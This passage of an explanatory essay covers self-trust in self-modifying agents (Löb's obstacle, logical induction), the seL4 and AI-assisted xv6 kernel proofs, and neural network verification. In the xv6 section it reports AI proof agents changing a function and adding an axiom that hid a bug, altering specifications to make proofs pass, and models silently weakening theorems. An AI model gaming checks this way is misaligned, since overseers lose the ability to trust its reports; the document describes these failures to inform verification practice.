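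Starting higher in the series only postpones this. A system that begins with T₁₀₀₀ and rewrites itself once a minute reaches plain T in under 17 hours. Mathematicians can extend the series beyond the whole numbers by labelling theories with infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the rewrites still run out. Plain T may be strong enough for most practical purposes, so the last agent mainly lacks the ability to approve a successor.

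### Keeping the standard fixed

A₁ can avoid the problem by proving only that A₂ acts solely on proofs in T and requires the same of its own successors. A₁ still can't prove that A₂'s actions will be safe, but this property is an inductive invariant over versions, so people who trust T can conclude that every version is safe. The self-verifying theorem prover of 2009 works similarly, since none of its eleven levels has to show that the simplest checker is correct.

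A system that approves successors because they use T can never move to a stronger theory. It also follows a rule instead of pursuing its goal, since it can't itself conclude that the rule keeps the lights safe. This may be a good trade-off for people who want to bound a system's behaviour, but it is less attractive for a system that is supposed to work out for itself which changes serve its goal.

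### Trust with a countdown

Another approach, known as parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. It adds to T a symbol k for an unspecified whole number, and this rule:

If the theory proves a statement about k, and k > 0, then the statement holds for k − 1.

The controllers' goal is now that the lights are never both green for the next k seconds. Suppose A₁ hands over to A₂ after one second. A₂ will act only on a proof that the lights are safe for k seconds after the handover. By the new rule, A₁ can conclude only that they are safe for k − 1 of those seconds. But A₁ also directly checks the second before the handover, which makes up for the lost second and gives the k seconds its own goal requires.

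The theory is consistent, unlike the stronger self-trusting one. When k is 0, the new rule has no effect, so whatever the theory proves about k is true of 0. The rule is therefore correct when k is 1, so whatever the theory proves about k is also true of 1, and so on through the whole numbers.

We can infer from this that the lights are safe forever, but the controllers can prove only that the lights are safe for k seconds, and they cannot rule out that k is small. The method also needs a goal that can be divided into deadlines. Safety properties fit this requirement, but "east–west eventually turns green" does not, because it has no deadline.

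Too much self-trust can prevent such goals from being achieved. If each agent could rely on its successor to make the light turn green at some point, the first agent could leave the job to the second, the second to the third, and so on, and the light would stay red for ever. MIRI's researchers call this the procrastination paradox. Any method that gets round the Löbian obstacle must also avoid this paradox.

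In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) reports that he and Benja Fallenstein had shown that certain proof-based agents can license successors similar to themselves in environments about which the agents can prove some basic "nice properties". He shows that causal graphs (diagrams of what affects what) with a particular structure are one such environment.

### Weakening the logic

One can change what the agent claims about its conclusions instead of changing the theory's axioms. In *Paradoxes of rational agency*, agents reason about whether a statement is "assertible", a weaker notion than truth. An agent can then affirm that its successor's conclusions are assertible, but it cannot infer that they are true.

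*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that don't always know whether they know something. Löb's argument then fails at step 3, which requires □L to imply □□L. The paper argues that such a logic fits human-like agents with imperfect information. The logic is less useful for a program that searches for proofs in arithmetic, because there □L does imply □□L, and the designer can't change that.

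### Replacing proof with probability

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz asked whether an agent could at least have accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. Let P(φ) be the probability that the agent gives to a sentence φ, which may itself be about P. They required that, for any sentence φ and any rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

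The agent is certain of every true statement that places one of its probabilities strictly between two bounds. There is a proof that some assignment of probabilities satisfies both this condition and the usual laws of probability.

The strict inequalities matter because the agent cannot always be certain of the exact probability it assigns. Let φ be the sentence "P(φ) is less than one half". If P(φ) were below one half, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of φ, which would make P(φ) equal to 1. If P(φ) were above one half, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain that φ is false, which would make P(φ) equal to 0. So P(φ) is exactly one half. The agent is certain that P(φ) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or in any narrower range around one half, but it never becomes certain of the exact value.

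This gives up perfect self-knowledge, which seems a small loss. A larger drawback is that the system is not computationally feasible, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust*. They also write that Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he didn't show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors.

### Reasoning about smarter successors

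The aim is for an agent to trust a successor cleverer than itself, but the agent can't predict everything the successor will do, because then it would already be as clever. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set this out in 2013 as the Vingean principle, named after Vernor Vinge. Similarly, the programmers of a strong chess engine can't predict its moves, but they expect it to win. In a report on "Vingean reflection", announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares argue that a theory of self-improvement should respect this principle and that the usual expected-utility framework does not.

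Proof-based agents do respect it. A₁ tries to prove that any action A₂ takes will be safe, without knowing which action A₂ will take. Fallenstein and Soares conceded that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs, but thought proof-based agents were the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein list Vingean reflection alongside logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what you know but that you haven't had time to work out. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published logical induction, a method for handling this uncertainty.

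The method works like a market in which each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the sentence's probability. Ten such shares cover the possible values of a digit of π that nobody has yet computed. If each share costs 20 cents, a trader can sell one of each for $2 and later pay out only $1. A logical inductor sets its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits of this kind while risking only a limited amount. The prices for a typical digit therefore settle near 10 cents until someone computes it.

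A logical inductor comes to trust its later beliefs. If it learns only that it will later give a sentence a probability of at least 90%, it gives that sentence roughly 90% or more now. It also comes to assign a high probability to T having no short proof of a contradiction, and the length that counts as short can grow over time. It never becomes certain that T is consistent, so these properties don't conflict with Gödel's or Löb's theorems.

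In exchange, it gives up certainty, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful deadline. The known algorithm is far too slow to use, and, as Demski and colleagues point out, its early beliefs can be almost anything. That is a serious weakness in a system that has to decide soon whether to rewrite itself.

### Tiling without proofs

Demski and colleagues returned to successor trust in 2025, this time with agents that maximise expected utility. They looked for conditions under which such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This is easy to show for an agent that chooses all its future actions in one huge calculation, but such an agent never has to trust a later self. It is harder to show for an agent that makes each decision when it comes up.

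Such an agent can have good reason to change itself. Suppose someone offers it a red and a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and then offers the buttons again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing if the two presses differ. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, it does better on average by pressing red. It would gain from rewriting itself to make both choices together.

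Their main theorem therefore assumes that such coordination problems don't arise. It also assumes that each self-modification changes the response to only one observation, and that the agent can judge how good a future choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that the assumption comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

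### Whether real systems have this problem

An obvious objection is that nobody builds AI systems that wait for a proof before they change. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat the Gödel machine as a theoretical ceiling. The systems they review update a model's parameters, or its prompts, memory and tools, using experience and feedback. The agent in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) writes proofs for Lean to check, but even it has to pass only basic execution tests, not a proof, before a rewrite of its own code can run.

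The obstacle also remains when computing power is limited, because a version of Löb's theorem applies to proofs of bounded length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses this version to obtain cooperation between programs that read each other's code before choosing to cooperate or defect. One such program, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate. When DupocBot meets its own copy, finding such a proof would make both cooperate, so the statement "both cooperate" is true if it is provable. By the bounded theorem, the statement is provable once the limit is large enough, and both programs cooperate. This works because finding the proof causes the cooperation, unlike in the crossing example, where proving that the crossing is safe doesn't make it safe.

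The usual reply to the objection is that the obstacle limits any justified self-trust. Proof is the strongest kind of justification, so if a perfect prover can't justify trusting an equally strong prover, a system with weaker reasons can hardly do better. A system that bases its self-trust on a good track record also relies on its own memory and judgement to assess that record.

I think this reply is right about certainty but too strong about confidence. Logical induction shows that a reasoner can come to trust its later beliefs highly without proving them right, and people trust their own reasoning in much the same way. But a long series of changes requires very high confidence in each one. To have a 99% chance of making a billion self-modifications without a bad one, a system needs the risk from each to be about one in 100 billion. A track record can't show that the risk is that low, for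 the same reason that testing can't show that an aircraft's software is safe enough.

The obstacle also limits only what a system can prove about itself and its equals. People can still choose a theory they trust and require the system to stay within it. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) builds a small programming system that works this way. Programs can change the rules by which the system runs them, but each change needs a proof, checked by Lean's kernel, that everything that worked before still gives the same result. For example, the system accepts a change that gives a meaning to using a number as a function, so that applying 2 to 3 and 4 multiplies all three numbers to give 24. It refuses a change that would double every numerical result, because 1 + 2 would no longer be 3.

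The rule for accepting changes can itself be changed, but only through another gate one level up. Language models can propose both the changes and the proofs without needing to be trusted, but people still have to trust Lean's kernel, which stays outside the system. The proofs establish only that old programs behave as before, which is much easier to specify than "this change is an improvement". Amin leaves open which combinations of system and gate can't work at all.

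## Verified software from the seL4 kernel to AI-written proofs, 2009 to 2026

Amin's system requires a proof with every change, which is practical only if proofs take little work. For most of the history of verified software, they were extremely laborious. The best-known proof took about 20 person-years and covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

### seL4

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug there can undermine everything else on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented a machine-checked proof about a small kernel of the same name, which has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

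They described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification states what each request to the kernel should do. An executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is what actually runs. Using the proof assistant Isabelle, they proved that each level does only what the level above allows:

Behaviours(C code) ⊆ Behaviours(executable specification) ⊆ Behaviours(abstract specification)

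If no behaviour of the abstract specification crashes the kernel, then no behaviour of the C code does either.

About 80% of the properties the seL4 team proved concerned preserving invariants. These take a lot of work to prove because each proof has to cover the whole kernel. If the kernel keeps its waiting programs in a chain of pointers, for example, someone must show that no other pointer operation in the kernel can break the chain. To keep the proof manageable, the team designed seL4 to run on a single processor with interrupts mostly switched off, and kept device drivers outside the kernel.

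Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, counts 200,000 lines of proof for the 7,500 lines of C it verified, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (zoep, 2026) puts the effort at 20 person-years.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, memory caches and hardware worked correctly. The team later removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors by checking the compiled program against the C code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, which cover about 340 lines of assembly on ARM processors, 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the correct behaviour of any device that writes directly to memory, since such a device could overwrite the kernel. Another proof shows that programs can't learn each other's secrets without permission, but it doesn't cover timing, so a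 program might still infer something from how long an operation takes.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found no record of how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. The seL4 project now has such a record for one kernel. Its developers report no functional defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. In that time they found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about the compiler and hardware. The proof failed only in its assumptions, which is where Ord and colleagues' formula would lead one to look.

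People who set out to break verified software have had similar results. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof, in Rocq, that the compiled program does what the source code says. Researchers spent six years of processor time testing it with randomly generated programs. By early 2011, it was the only compiler they had tested for which they could no longer find a program that it compiled wrongly. In HACMS, a programme run by the American military research agency DARPA, an autonomous helicopter used seL4 to separate its critical software from the rest. Attackers who were given control of the camera's software couldn't reach the flight controls.

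### The xv6 proof

Seventeen years after seL4, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. AI agents did most of the proof work. The xv6 kernel, which was not designed for verification, has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. It runs on several processor cores at once, accepts interrupts while running, and has a file system that is meant to survive power cuts.

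The proof covers the compiled kernel byte by byte, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It contains about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, of which tools generated roughly 330,000 and agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote the other 1.27 million. About 725,000 lines concern the xv6 kernel itself, or 109 lines of proof per line of code, four times the ratio for seL4. The ratio is higher partly because the proof covers individual steps within a machine instruction. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also preferred long proofs that spell everything out, because Rocq checks them faster than short ones that require a search. Nobody has to read the proofs, and Rocq checks the whole development in 81 minutes.

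The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus computer rental. Even if Kaashoek and Zeldovich had both worked on it every day, they would have spent less than seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. The comparison somewhat overstates how much the agents helped, because the seL4 team had to invent many of its methods, whereas they had long experience of verifying file systems and could build on existing logics and an existing model of the processor. But xv6 is the harder kind of kernel to verify, and these differences are too small to explain the whole gap.

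Kaashoek and Zeldovich used concurrent separation logic, which requires each proof to state which memory and devices a function owns at each moment. Data shared by several functions belongs to a lock, and a function may use the data only while it holds that lock. This method exposed a bug that is easy to miss in testing. The kernel had two routes for sending characters to the console, and each checked that the console's queue had room before adding to it. Each route passed its own proof, but the proofs could not be combined because each gave its route ownership of the queue. Nothing prevented both routes from checking for room at the same moment and then together overflowing the queue.

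They found 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the text-search program grep. Testing had missed one of the kernel bugs because the test environment didn't follow the official RISC-V specification. Depending on its mode, a RISC-V processor either records which pages of memory programs have used or interrupts the kernel to do so. Under the specification, it should start in the interrupting mode, which the kernel couldn't handle. Developers had tested xv6 only on an emulator that starts in the other mode.

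### The console theorem as a bound

From the kernel proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich derived a theorem about what a user can see. A behaviour here is a record of when the power went on and off, what the user typed and what the console displayed. The theorem has the form

if the user has typed only covered commands, the output so far is legal.

The covered commands include echo, which repeats its text, cat, which displays a file, and several ways of combining them.

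| The user types | The console displays | Under the theorem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `echo hello world` | hello world | allowed |
| `echo foo` | exec echo failed | allowed |
| `echo foo` | bar | disallowed |
| `seccomp xx` | anything, until the next restart | unspecified until then |
| `echo xx > /sh` | anything, even after a restart | unspecified |

The error message in the second row is legal because the kernel may run out of memory. To rule out the third row, the proof has to exclude every fault that could turn "foo" into "bar", in any interleaving of the processor cores. The proof also covers power cuts, so if the user saves the word "again" in a file, turns the machine off and on, and displays the file, the only legal text is "again" or an error message.

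The last row is unspecified because the command overwrites the shell, the program that reads the user's commands. After that, the console's output is unpredictable, although the theorem still guarantees that the kernel stays intact. The proof therefore guarantees its claims about the console only until the user first runs a command outside the covered set. Returning to covered commands does not restore the guarantee.

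The command `seccomp xx` runs any program xx in a sandbox, where the kernel refuses its requests to open, create or delete files or to stop other programs. The program can still print anything, including a fake shell prompt, so the theorem doesn't cover the console until the next restart. But xx can't change any file that it didn't already have open when it started. The sandbox therefore limits what a program can do even if nobody has analysed it, which is valuable when proofs about the program itself are infeasible, as they often are for neural networks.

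### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is a safety property, so an xv6 machine that never displayed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system in an emulator to confirm that it responds, but they haven't proved liveness, for example that every program keeps making progress.

Proofs of safety and liveness don't show that programs can't spy on each other. We can check those properties one run at a time, but no single run reveals a leak. To show that a program can't learn a secret, we have to compare two runs that differ only in the secret and show that the program sees the same thing in both. The seL4 team has proved a result of this kind, but it doesn't cover leaks through timing.

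The theorem also depends on a model of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the processor model adopted by RISC-V International, the body behind the design, and wrote the models of shared memory, the disk and other devices themselves. The proof attempt revealed a bug in the processor model that let one core accidentally restore another program's access to memory just after a different core had withdrawn it.

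To test these models, they ran 77 small programs on an emulator, a physical circuit board and a simulated chip, and checked whether the models could reproduce each result. They found 35 discrepancies. For instance, their disk model carried out requests in order, while the emulator sometimes reordered them, so they changed the model and repaired the proofs. At least one discrepancy remains, in the small store of recent address translations that processors keep. The model requires the processor to discard an entry that the emulator kept. The theorem applies only if the hardware model allows everything the real machine can do, and the model doesn't allow this behaviour. The discrepancy may be harmless for xv6, but the proof can't show that it is.

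So testing is still necessary, only now it tests the model instead of the kernel.

### How the agents failed

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, most of them short, such as a request to finish one function's proof. The agents were good at proving clearly stated theorems but bad at choosing concepts. On the file system, they described everything in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, and the statements became too long to manage. They finished only after Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them define files and directories first. On several other tasks, an agent kept adding lemmas and case distinctions for days without getting closer to the goal, and the remedy was to discard its work and state the task better.

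The research organisation Basis had a failure of this kind on a larger scale when it tried to have AI models build a verified compiler. The attempt produced 93,000 lines of Lean, but the proofs remained incomplete. Much shorter efforts have succeeded. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that ten agents built a small verified programming language in a weekend, with 52 complete theorems in about 7,400 lines. zoep had Claude prove a step of an existing compiler correct in four days and 7,800 lines, after months of manual work on a comparable proof. Claude used a published proof of a related step as a template, and zoep explained the underlying reasoning when it got stuck. The number of lines is clearly a poor measure of progress, and it seems to matter more whether somebody has already found the right concepts.

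When asked to prove that one xv6 function was correct, an agent changed the function and added a new axiom, which hid a bug that it hadn't noticed. Agents also altered specifications to make proofs easier, sometimes leaving the specifications meaningless. Rocq accepts such proofs because it checks only that the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms. Kaashoek and Zeldovich responded by putting each specification in its own file, which agents working on the proof were not supposed to change, and by automatically listing the axioms that the final theorem depends on.

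Even so, they nearly missed a serious gap. Late in the project they asked an agent whether every part was finished, expecting it to be. The agent replied that the theorem about surviving power cuts was vacuous, because it assumed the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had noted this in a design document, but the document contained so many minor details that neither author had read that far.

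### Benchmarks and very large proofs

Scores have risen quickly on benchmarks that supply the statement to be proved. One earlier system proved 88 out of 1,077 theorems from the seL4 proof, or about 8%. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 77.6% on theorems from the seL4 proof. Its system uses a small language model to propose the next step of a proof, repairs steps that Isabelle rejects, and discards any branch for which it finds a counterexample. The system needed training on seL4's own proofs, since two of the best general models of late 2025 failed even on a theorem that experts had proved in three steps.

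General models soon caught up on other tasks. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) asked models to write code for 423 Lean specifications and prove that the code met each one. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% when allowed up to 50 attempts to improve its answer using feedback from Lean. Yao concluded that the field needs harder benchmarks, taken from modern code.

The largest proofs are in mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude agents produced the first complete machine-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The formalization follows a known proof and has 13 million lines of Lean. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must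 rely on machines to check new results* explains that mathematicians could trust the result within a day because they could cross-check it with several independently written versions of Lean's kernel.

In 1979, De Millo and colleagues dismissed an unread 20,000-line proof. Mathematicians now accept one nearly a thousand times longer, and they can do so because its conclusion, Fermat's Last Theorem, is short. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A program confirmed that the agents had proved the same statement that Lean's mathematical library already contained. For the Riemann hypothesis, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that the communities around Lean and its library separately checked that the formal statement matches the accepted definition.

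The corresponding statement for xv6 is much longer. To understand the console theorem, a reader has to know 4,627 lines of definitions, of which 1,591 describe what the console may display and most of the rest describe memory and devices. The processor model adds another 21,212 lines. Together these are almost four times as long as the kernel. But the processor model can be reused for other programs, so many people have an interest in getting it right.

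### What cheap proof changes

AI agents that can quickly redo proofs largely remove another of the 1979 objections, that changing a program would make its verification worthless. Maurer had hoped that a proof would change only somewhat more than the program did. For xv6 it changed far more, because recompiling the kernel moves its code to new addresses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times during the project, and the typical update altered 2,822 lines of specification and proof. Agents did this work in a median of 35 minutes, with two prompts. The longest update took about 12 hours because the new version added a check, so the specification had to change as well.

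Deciding what the specification should say has not become easy in the same way. The xv6 function that stops a program had a bug. If someone asked it to stop program number 0, which doesn't exist, it would stop an unrelated program that started later. This broke none of the kernel's safety properties, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed it only because the specification they were writing for the function looked strange. If an agent had written the specification to match the code, the bug would have been proved to be correct behaviour.

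Auditing is also hard to delegate. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a 2025 attempt to formalise a paper on concurrent programs with Claude. More than 60% of the Lean code was definitions rather than theorems. The writer, an expert who had worked on the original paper, trusted the proofs but had much less confidence in the definitions. zoep warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem in order to prove it. The xv6 project reduced this problem by deriving everything from one final theorem. A mistake in an internal function's specification then either breaks the final proof or doesn't affect what the theorem guarantees, so people need to audit only the final statement and its definitions.

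Some software has no agreed specification to audit. Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains, has no formal specification apart from its compiler. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes an attempt to write one in Lean, together with a public challenge that awards points for cases where the specification and the compiler disagree. The specification's developers expect many such cases. The challenge is again a form of testing, this time of the specification, and it works only because there is a compiler to compare against. It won't reveal cases where the compiler does something programmers don't want and the specification matches it.

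### Deployed software and the sceptics

Companies have started to verify software that people already use. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes work on SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, and a Google project on zerocopy, a Rust library. Rust normally prevents memory errors, but programmers can mark code as "unsafe" to switch off some of the checks, and such code accounts for about two thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software. In the Google project, developers annotate unsafe code with the conditions that make it safe, in a form that Lean can check, and AI agents can supply the proofs. Start-ups, the large AI companies and the British funding agency ARIA are also investing in verification.

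Cade Metz of *The New York Times* reports the main sceptical reply, which is that software is messier than mathematics, somebody has to specify how each application should behave, and designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use it. The xv6 theorem illustrates the last point. A fraudster can defeat its console guarantee without exploiting any bug, by persuading a user to type `echo xx > /sh`. Adding users to the model would help only if someone could describe what users will do, and a fraudster would look for behaviour the description leaves out.

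This reply is right about what applications are for, but it is weaker against the plan to remove the flaws that attackers exploit, because much of that work doesn't require specifying what users want. Nearly every program can reasonably be required never to write outside the memory it owns, and one specification of that requirement can serve them all. Cryptographic code has published mathematical standards. The projects at Microsoft and Google are therefore in areas where the specification is either short or already written, so their success is little evidence of how hard it would be to verify a payroll system.

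## Bounding what neural networks can do, 2017 to 2026

Nobody can write down exactly which photographs show a cat, so people train neural networks to recognise cats instead of programming the rules. Without such a specification, nobody can prove that a network is right about every photograph. But a trained network is a fixed calculation, and we can prove narrower statements about it, for example that it gives the same answer for every image that differs only slightly from a particular one.

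Most of this work has the same form. Choose a region X of inputs and a region Y of permitted outputs, and write N(x) for the network's output on input x. The task is to prove that

N(x) ∈ Y for every x in X

or to find an input in X for which it fails. The inputs are usually numbers that vary continuously, so there is no list of cases to work through as there was for the traffic lights.

### A network with two neurons

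A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Interval arithmetic bounds a network's output by tracking only the smallest and largest value that each quantity can have. Suppose a network has one input x, which lies between 0 and 1, and two neurons that both compute ReLU(x). Its output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives the output a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1.

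That range is an over-approximation because interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons having the same input. It is tight enough to prove that the output never exceeds 2, but not that it never exceeds 0.2.

Splitting the input region tightens the bound. For x between 0 and 0.5, the same calculation gives a range from −0.5 to 0.5, and it gives the same range for the other half. With ten pieces, each gives a range from −0.1 to 0.1. But with d inputs, cutting each input's range into ten pieces makes 10ᵈ boxes, and even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 inputs.

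Tracking how quantities depend on each other usually gives tighter bounds. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses sets called zonotopes, which describe every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Here x = 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is the unknown. Since x is never negative, both neurons also equal 0.5 + 0.5e, and subtracting one from the other gives exactly 0.

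This no longer works if x lies between −1 and 1, because ReLU bends at zero. A tool can then bound each neuron between two straight lines. ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and at least ax, for any slope a from 0 to 1. With a = 0, the output's range is −1 to 1, as before. With a = ½, the range is −½ to ½, because (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = ½. Carrying bounds like these through a network layer by layer is called bound propagation, and the best tools adjust the slopes automatically.

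The tool can close the remaining gap by splitting on the neurons, which means checking each side of their bend separately. When x is negative, both neurons output 0, and when x is positive, both output x, so the difference is 0 in each case. There are only two cases here because both neurons bend at the same point, but n neurons that could be on either side of their bend give up to 2ⁿ combinations.

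### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied case splitting to neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system's developers had used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was awkward for certified aircraft hardware. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five inputs, which are the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

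Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out a fault between the simulated points. But checking every on/off combination of 300 neurons would mean 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases. Reluplex treats the network as a set of linear equations and inequalities. It lets a neuron's value temporarily violate the ReLU rule, then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into cases only after repairing it five times. Each split also tightens the bounds on other neurons. Katz and colleagues found that Reluplex often needed to split only about 10% of the neurons.

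They checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result |
| --- | --- |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold (a low score is good) | proved for 41 networks, ran out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | each proved for 42 networks |
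| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | proved for the one network checked |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | ran out of time on the one network checked |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the property didn't take this into account. The successful proofs concern only the advice. Proving that the aircraft stay apart would also require a world model, a mathematical description of how the aircraft move when they follow the advice.

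Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. One way to see why it is hard is to turn a logic puzzle into a network. Let each input stand for a statement, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "A or B or C" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

which is 1 if at least one statement is true and 0 if none is. Inputs such as 0.5 would be cheating, but a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1, so a second output can detect them. Asking whether such a network can ever report that every clause is true is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle. Nobody knows a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle, and one exists only if P = NP. As with Rice's theorem, a particular network may still be easy.

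### The state of the art in 2026

Developers of verification tools have competed every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on a graphics processor with case splitting. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

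Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems. The winner usually took less than three seconds per problem, whereas Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours per network on the first property. Part of the difference is due to much newer hardware.

| Networks | Parameters | What the tools must prove or refute | Solved by the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | rules about the advice | 186 of 186 |
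| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | small changes to between one and all 150,528 input values don't change the answer | 18 of 18 |
| Two image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | small changes to the image don't change the answer | 160 of 200 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | changes of up to 1/255 in each value don't change the answer | 123 of 200 |

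The number of parameters (the weights and other numbers a network learns) is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are hard to verify because they contain many operations besides ReLU, and each needs its own approximation. The vision transformers in the contest have only two or three layers. The people who proposed them had also removed the easiest images, which lowers the score.

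A different tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems. But the contest accepts a claimed proof unless someone produces a valid counterexample, and the proposers had removed nearly every image for which they could find a counterexample. A program that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well on these problems. ACT, which finished tenth, also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the main track. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 such answers, and the winner gave one.

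These tools are sound in theory but have bugs, and relying on their results means trusting their code. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, much as Lean's kernel checks proofs. Another weakness is that many tools model networks using exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds after every step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing techniques can't rule out faults in the software that actually runs, and provides 912 test problems written in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

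The image results are also narrow, because each proof covers only small changes to one chosen image and does not apply to the next photograph a camera takes. Even these proofs can take a lot of computation. One benchmark uses networks trained to resist small changes to the image. If each colour value may change by up to 8 steps out of 255, one of these networks classifies 57% of a standard set of test images correctly, but the strongest tool could prove the answer stable for only 35%. Proving rules that cover every possible input is practical mainly for networks with few input variables, such as control systems with two to six.

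### The distance to language models

The main-track benchmark closest to language models is safeNLP. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons sorts the result into one of two classes, such as whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The tools check only the small network. For each sentence, the proposers generated rewordings that keep its meaning and drew a box around the resulting points. The tools then check whether the network puts every point in the box into the same class. The winner reached an answer for all 1,080 boxes and found a counterexample in 662. A counterexample is a point in the box, though, and may not correspond to any sentence.

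*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports checks on the whole of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The checks test whether the model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change very slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 text samples. These certificates are not proofs, because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2 that was chosen by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54%, but some of its certificates in the tests were wrong. With a factor of 2, there were no errors in 450 checks. If the checks were independent, this supports an error rate below about one in 150, by the 3/n rule.

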